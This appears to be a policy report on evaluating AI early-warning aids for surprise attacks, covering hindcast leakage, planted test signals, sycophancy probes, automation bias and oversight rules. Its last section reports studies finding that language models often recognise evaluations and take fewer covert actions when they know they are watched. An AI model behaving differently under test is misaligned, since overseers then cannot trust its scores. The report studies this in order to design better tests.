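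Because of leakage, a failed hindcast is more informative than a successful one. If an aid misses the 1973 attack even though its training text describes it, that is a bad sign, but an instruction to forget what happened may have made it overcautious. In Nemkova's test, GPT-4o answered "no" for Israel in October 2023. OpenAI gives that month as the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have included some early reports of the attack.

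### Leaks through searches and cutoff dates

A model with no memory of an event can still find the outcome by searching. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Search rankings also reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with COVID-19.

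An offline archive with reliable dates avoids most of this. However, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, it also prevents a model from searching the live web as it would in normal use. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an archive with live searches that they screen for later material. If the screening misses even one page about a war's outbreak, that case is spoiled.

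Stated cutoff dates are unreliable too. One version of GPT-4o answered that it had no knowledge of a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, but gave the meeting's date when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was that November. They concede that the date might have been a guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting. They recommend testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

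### Testing directly for memory

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured models' memory by giving them only a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asking whether the American economy had grown at an annual rate above 2 per cent in that quarter. A model with no relevant knowledge would presumably guess, scoring an AUC of about 0.5.

That was the wrong baseline. A small model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, although its training data could not have included their outcomes. It probably benefited from general associations between dates and good or bad times. Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 over the whole period. Six of them clearly beat a set of models trained only on text from before each quarter tested, so those six had memorised some information about the outcomes.

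The researchers then tested whether this memory improved real forecasts of growth. The largest improvement they measured was 3.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Their test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 to 13 per cent or more, so it could have missed a smaller real effect.

The study is about economics, but a warning office could use the same probe. The office could give the model two countries and a month, with no reports, and ask whether one attacked the other. If the model does much better than one without access to the outcomes, it is unsuitable for a hindcast on those cases. The probe would be most useful for obscure crises, because a model almost certainly remembers famous ones such as Pearl Harbor.

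### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest solution would be a model trained only on text from before the attack. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, TypewriterLM, which they trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. It has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

To check TypewriterLM's cutoff, the researchers gave it short descriptions of 2,344 historical events with their years and measured its surprisal. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and the surprisal of a piece is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. A word with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10. The researchers added up the bits for each description and year, then divided by the length in bytes (a byte is roughly one English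 letter). TypewriterLM's surprisal rose for events around and after 1913, while that of a modern model from Meta stayed fairly flat.

Some text from after the cutoff still got into TypewriterLM's training data. The model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first issue. The best version of the model correctly explained and dated only 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of later ones. The 0.1 per cent is weak evidence of a clean cutoff, because a model with such poor recall could have absorbed leaked facts without being able to repeat them.

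A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) show it correctly naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, although their text attributes this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters. They say the larger model also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. A model with that knowledge could not give a fair hindcast of Pearl Harbor.

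Surprisal does not always reveal such contamination. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books selected as written before 1840. A search of the books found later material, but none of Liu's tests on the model exposed it. The model's surprisal began to rise for events of the 1820s, because the court chronicles in its training text ended in 1820. Adding later chronicles to a smaller version reduced the rise, so surprisal reflected which sources the model had learned from.

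### Why surprisal is not a forecast

A sentence about an attack can have low surprisal even if the model assigned the attack a low probability, because most of the bits come from wording, names and style. Suppose a 100-byte sentence has a surprisal of 1 bit per byte, or 100 bits in total. Lowering the model's probability for the attack itself from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would add only about 5.6 bits, raising the average to 1.06 bits per byte. An unfamiliar place name could easily add as much.

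A forecast also has to cover every way of describing the event and weigh the event against the possibility that nothing happens. Two sentences about the same crossing of the Suez Canal can have very different surprisals, even though the crossing has only one probability. To get a forecast from an old-text model, testers would have to give it the reports available on a date, ask whether an attack will follow within a month, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They would then need to check such probabilities against what happened in other crises, including those that ended without an attack.

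Models trained only on old text may not be good enough for this test yet. If one missed the attack, the evidence might have been too weak, or the model might have been unable to interpret it. A success would show that a machine could have predicted the attack from those reports, but a government that uses a different model would learn little about its own aid.

### Disguised cases and live forecasts

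Testers can disguise a case by changing names, dates and geography, but a model may still recognise a surprise crossing of a waterway on a religious holiday. If the test set mixes famous attacks with forgotten exercises, the model can then infer that a case it recognises was probably an attack. Disguising a case also removes knowledge that an analyst would rightly use, such as what Sadat had said about his war aims.

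A more useful test is to alter one detail of a file, such as whether field hospitals have moved forward, and see whether the forecast changes by a sensible amount. An altered case has no true outcome, so this test measures whether an aid responds to evidence, not how often its forecasts are right. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using both altered events and real ones that models recall poorly. Poorly recalled military build-ups are especially attractive for a hindcast, though their files usually contain little evidence.

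Live forecasting avoids leakage completely because the agency records each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. But it is slow. If two suitable surprise attacks happened worldwide each year, collecting 30 would take 15 years, and the agency would have replaced the model long before then.

A middle option is to test a model on recent events from after its training ended, as in the Iran war test. Wang and colleagues have automated this by generating new questions for any past date. Their first set contains 287 questions in nine fields. However, each new model has a later training cutoff, so an agency has fewer wars to test on whenever it upgrades.

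### What 12 cases can show

Suppose an agency solves all these problems, tests its aid on 12 real attacks and finds no misses. If the aid's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 12 is (1 − m)¹². That chance is 5 per cent when m is about 22 per cent, so the agency can rule out only miss rates above that level at 95 per cent confidence. An aid that misses one attack in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of catching all 12.

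| Attacks tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 12 cases raises the limit to about 34 per cent. The limit also holds only if the cases are independent and resemble future attacks. If half of the 12 repeat the same pattern, such as an exercise that turns into an invasion, the 12 may count as only six independent cases, and the limit with no misses rises to 39 per cent.

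Small sets also make it hard to tell which of two aids is better. Suppose one aid catches all 12 attacks and its rival catches nine. If the two were equally good, the three cases on which they differ would still all favour the first aid one time in eight.

Testing many aids makes it more likely that one will get a perfect score by luck. If a developer tries 20 aids that each miss 22 per cent of attacks, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 12 is 64 per cent. Variants of the same model would share many errors, which lowers that figure, but the best aid's score would still overstate its accuracy. The agency should reserve some cases, let developers tune their aids on the rest, and run the chosen aid on the reserved cases once.

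## Tests and oversight while an aid is in use

Hindcasts cover only a few real attacks, and they usually test the aid without the people who rely on it. A government can test the aid and its users together during ordinary work. Each failure described so far needs its own test, because an aid that passes one test can easily fail another.

| Failure | Test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The aid or its users overlook rare events | Plant simulated signals in the day's data | How far each signal travels before someone dismisses it |
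| An adversary conditions the detector | Have an opposing team plan a deception | How many exercises the team needs to hide a mobilisation |
| A language model agrees with its user | Submit the same evidence with the user's view reversed | How much the probability changes |
| People accept wrong outputs | Record the analyst's judgement before showing the output | How often a correct judgement becomes a wrong one |

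### Planted signals

For years, airports have tested screeners with threat-image projection, software that adds a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who report the item learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss it also get a message. Supervisors can therefore estimate how often each screener would catch a bomb, even though most screeners will never see a real one.

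People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) attributed much of this effect to hasty answers, because it largely disappeared when people could correct their last response.

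That finding is encouraging for analysts, who can correct their answers. But radiologists in a hospital, who are not rushing to press a key either, still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half were cancers, they missed 12 per cent.

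In a warning office, a planted signal might be a few invented reports about fuel deliveries and field hospitals. Suppose testers plant 40 such signals in a year. The aid flags 34, the analysts open 30 of those alerts, and they pass 18 on to the head of the desk. A better detector could recover at most six of the 22 lost signals, because the aid flagged the other 16 and the analysts left four of those alerts unopened and explained away 12.

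Forty planted signals also give a more precise estimate of the miss rate than 12 historical attacks. If all 40 got through, the office could rule out a miss rate above about 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 22 per cent for the 12 attacks. That limit applies only to signals like the planted ones, and a signal invented by a colleague is probably easier to spot than preparations an adversary is trying to hide.

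The main objection to planting test signals is that they can cause a real alarm. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that satellites and radars had detected nothing. In April 2006, officials cleared the security area of Atlanta's airport for about two hours after a screener reported a suspicious image that the software had failed to identify as a test.

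A warning office can limit this risk by having a controller on duty who knows about each test and ends it before any report leaves the building. The controller must also find and delete every copy of the invented reports, or they may turn up in another office's summary or in the training data for the next model. This arrangement does not test ministers, but they can take part in announced exercises.

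Frequent tests also give an analyst who sees convincing signs of war good reason to suspect a test. With 12 tests a year and one attack in 20 years, there are 240 tests for every real attack. The office has to insist on the same checks whether or not the analyst suspects a test.

Practice sessions on a separate system avoid both problems. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly once targets became rare again. Rarity had mostly changed people's threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to see one, so analysts who practised this way would probably catch more real signals but also raise more false alarms.

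### An opponent who tries to deceive the aid

An agency can test for conditioning by giving a team control of one side of a simulated border and asking it to mobilise without triggering an alert. The team might be limited to two exercises a year. The simple updating detector described earlier would fail after five exercises, and a better one might last for 30.

The result depends on what the team knows. A detector that fails only against people who have its exact settings is much safer than one that fails against people who know only that it updates. The agency should run the test under both conditions and have real analysts judge the alerts. But analysts will treat five exercises in one week differently from five exercises in five years, so the test measures the detector better than it measures the analysts.

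American intelligence agencies may run such tests under *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive allows staff to use "malicious techniques" against their own agency's AI if its chief AI officer approves in advance, but does not require anyone to do so.

### Reversing the user's view

Testing for sycophancy takes little effort and does not require knowing what the adversary is planning. The tester submits the same evidence three times, first with no opinion from the user, then with the user's opinion that the build-up is an exercise, and finally with the opinion that it is an attack. Suppose the model puts the probability of attack at 5, 3 and 9 per cent respectively. If the alert threshold is 4 per cent, the user's opinion that the build-up is an exercise would be enough to prevent an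 alert.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the tester should ask each version of the question perhaps 20 times and compare the averages. The versions should differ only in the opinion they state, because new evidence ought to change the answer.

An agency could build this test into the aid. Whenever an analyst includes an opinion in a question, the software could rerun the question with the opinion reversed and display both answers. This would take some computing time, but the analyst would see the problem in the current case instead of reading about it in an annual evaluation.

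### Recording a judgement before showing the output

If analysts see the aid's answer first, nobody can tell later what they would have thought without it. Having them write down a probability beforehand lets the office compare it with their final one. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment used this design.

Testers also need cases in which they know the aid is wrong, because a change of mind is not evidence of bias when the aid is right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

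Testers of warning aids should also plant a signal and suppress the aid's alert, to see whether analysts who have the reports in front of them still notice the signal. The aircraft experiments could not measure this.

Writing down a judgement first may reduce the bias as well as measure it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that made people think before they accepted an AI suggestion, including one in which they had to decide first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, so the size of the effect may not be the same for analysts. Analysts might also become attached to a probability they have written down and reject good advice.

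### Models, logs and the owner of the threshold

Testing is useful only if somebody keeps the results and has the authority to act on them. Using separately built models is one safeguard, and the agency can plant signals to check how often the models miss the same ones. Suppose each of two models misses 20 per cent of the planted signals. If their errors are independent, about 4 per cent of the signals will escape both models. If 15 per cent escape both, adding the second model raises the share caught only from 80 to 85 per cent, and the agency should look for a model that learned from different data.

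An agency also needs to log when models give conflicting results and when people override an alert. Each entry would give the time, the person and the reason. On the night before Hamas's attack, a shared log would have shown at least five warning signs dismissed within hours, mostly for the same reason.

When analysts override an alert, they will usually be right, because most alerts are false. If reviewers look only at the mistaken overrides, analysts will learn that overriding is dangerous and start passing every alert upwards. It is better to review a random sample of overrides, including ones that turned out well.

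Every claim in an AI-assisted report should also link to an original document, so that a reader can check the claim and a coordinator can count the independent sources. Such links would have given a reader a better chance of catching the error about the Chinese ship's cargo. However, the original document may itself be false, as it would have been for claims traced back to the stories that Egypt planted in 1973.

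The alert threshold needs a named owner, preferably an official who answers for both misses and false alarms. Otherwise a model update can change which cases trigger an alert without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a supplier updates a model and all its scores fall by a fifth. A military build-up that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.4 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.45. The owner should rerun old cases after every update and sign off on either the old threshold or a new one.

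Putting a correct score into words can hide a change in risk from a minister. Under ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), American analysts express likelihood in set phrases, and everything from 1 to 5 per cent is "remote" or "almost no chance". If an aid's estimate rises from 1 per cent to 4, the estimated risk quadruples but the phrase stays the same. Including both numbers in the report would avoid this.

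### Assigned dissent and real dissent

Israel has the longest experience with an official dissenter. After 1973 its military intelligence service set up a small review department, often called the devil's-advocate unit. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described its work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The unit's officers criticised the analysts' papers and wrote others arguing the opposite case. They also examined sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Their papers went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

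Kuperwasser attributed the unit's influence to the experience of its officers and the respect analysts had for them. Analysts who disagreed with their superiors could also write a "different opinion" memo. This is a favourable account by an insider, and it does not record how often the unit improved an estimate.

The safeguard failed in 2023, when the IDF's red teams largely accepted the official view of Hamas. They presumably relied on much the same intelligence as everyone else. V. did disagree, but she had to persuade officers who already held the opposite view. A useful procedure for junior dissent would have sent her analysis directly to someone with the authority to order a second look, and set a deadline for a reply.

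Experiments give some reason to prefer people like V. to appointed critics. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who actually held a minority view stimulated more and better ideas in a group than someone assigned to argue it. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that genuine disagreement reduced groups' preference for information that supported their choice more than an assigned advocate did.

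Assigned dissent seems better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. Most of this research used short problems with nothing at stake, so it cannot show what happens after an official critic has objected to every estimate for ten years. Betts warned in 1978 that colleagues may indulge such a critic and then disregard the criticism. They may soon treat a language model told to argue the other side the same way.

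The office can use the analysts' recorded judgements to find a real dissenter instead of appointing one. If nine analysts put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent and one puts it at 15, the head of the office can ask that analyst to write the opposing paper.

### Phua's four questions

If a warning survives all these checks but nobody is sure what it means, Phua's proposal in the RSIS commentary is to sort the possible responses before choosing one. The table applies the four questions to five examples, with illustrative answers.

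| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Hard-to-undo commitment? | Fewer options later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put more analysts on the problem | No | Yes | No | No |
| Send soldiers to their posts for a night | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Consult allies in private | If it leaks | Partly | Perhaps | Slightly |
| Call up reservists | Yes | At a cost | Perhaps | Yes |
| Accuse the adversary in public | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

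The earlier formula for the alert threshold, F / (F + M), applies to these questions because each response does a different amount of harm if the alarm is false. Suppose that acting on a real warning would prevent 1,000 units of harm. A response that does one unit of harm when the alarm is false is worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. The threshold rises to about 1 per cent for a response that does 10 units of harm, and to 20 per cent for one that does 250. A government could therefore set several thresholds for one aid and agree in advance on the response to each. Quiet responses usually prevent less harm than visible ones, which raises their thresholds somewhat.

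Adversaries sometimes discover steps taken in private. Phua notes that an adversary may interpret extra surveillance as a search for targets, and that talks meant to reassure allies may convince it that a coalition is forming. Visible steps also have advantages, since moving troops openly can deter an attack. Without requiring leaders to wait, the questions identify the decisions that need a better understanding of the warning. Someone should go back to the original evidence for those decisions.

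### What current rules require

The American rules cover many of these safeguards in general terms. The table compares the safeguards with the two ODNI directives and with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security.

| Safeguard | What public American rules require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in use | Agencies test AI for unexpected shifts in performance | Planted signals, and tests of the staff |
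| Judging before seeing the output | Staff can challenge and reject outputs | Any record of what they thought first |
| Several models | Agencies can quickly adopt models from several suppliers | Evidence that the models' errors differ |
| Log of overrides | Agencies audit their AI periodically | A log of overridden alerts |
| Traceable sources | Agencies keep data traceable as far as practicable | A source for every claim |
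| Owner of the threshold | Staff answer for decisions they make using AI | A named person who sets the threshold |
| Dissent | Analysts can take concerns to an ombuds | A deadline for urgent warnings |

ODNI's AI directive provides for a central register of models, which could show a coordinator that five offices had consulted the same one. Recipients should also learn, for example from a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. The White House order requires contracts to prevent suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

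Most of the AI directive does not apply to unmodified tools that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk practices as long as they report each waiver, normally within three days. The dissent route is slow because analysts outside ODNI must normally exhaust their own agency's procedures before they go to ODNI's ombuds.

These rules are also changing. The AI directive took its minimum risk practices from President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which the White House has now rescinded along with associated guidance. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the earlier framework gave concrete steps, while the new order offers agencies little guidance on protecting rights. The order called for a replacement governance policy within 90 days and standard test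 methods within 120. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so those deadlines fell in early September and early October. A classified annex was also planned, and it may contain some of the missing safeguards.

The intelligence provisions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) require agencies to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy and safety, and to develop test standards for widely available models, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. These requirements will achieve little for a warning aid if agencies report overall accuracy, because an aid that never raises an alert is right almost every week.

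The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons and requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. CSIS argues for extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Even with that change, the directive would probably not cover an aid that only estimates whether a neighbour will attack.

According to Phua, NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises accountability, explainability, reliability, traceability, governability and risk management. These principles are sound, but they do not specify how often an officer should test SINBAD or who may lower its threshold. Phua also points out that a reliable system with responsible operators can still push leaders to act before they understand a warning.

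Writers on analysis have suggested more specific rules, though none are binding. The Belfer Center (2024) published a call to update the American analytic standards, which do not mention AI, to make clear who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. Proposals in the CIA's journal in 2026 included separating the machine's contribution from the analyst's, describing the prompts, using several models, and reviewing cases in which AI contributed to a mistake. Other writing for the CIA focuses more on speed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the agency, argues that the intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change radically. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

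### Who checks the results

Secrecy makes outside review difficult. An agency that published what its aid had missed would show adversaries how to evade the aid. But under ODNI's AI directive, each agency audits its own AI, and Israel's experience after October 2023 shows how unsatisfactory it can be for an institution to investigate itself.

As an intermediate arrangement, inspectors from another agency with the necessary clearances could plant the signals and report the results to a legislative committee in closed session. Outsiders would still have to trust the committee, but not the agency alone. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have agencies survey their staff about analytic objectivity every year and send Congress the results. The survey could easily include a question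 about whether analysts feel free to contradict an aid.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models pose a problem that airport software does not, because a model may detect that a planted signal is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

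A model that suspects it is being tested may search the file more carefully or assume that the signs of attack were planted for it to find. Its hit rate on planted signals will then exaggerate how well it would do in a real crisis. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, but nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on warning of attack.

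An anomaly detector that counts aircraft cannot detect that it is being tested, though it may react to flaws in a doctored image. Because a language model might recognise a test, testers can build each planted file from real reports and change as little as possible. They can then ask a separate copy of the model to pick out the planted files from a set that also contains real ones. If the copy does no better than chance, the aid probably could not recognise them either. If it does much better, testers should treat a good score on those files as an upper limit on the aid's performance and rely more on the signals the aid missed.
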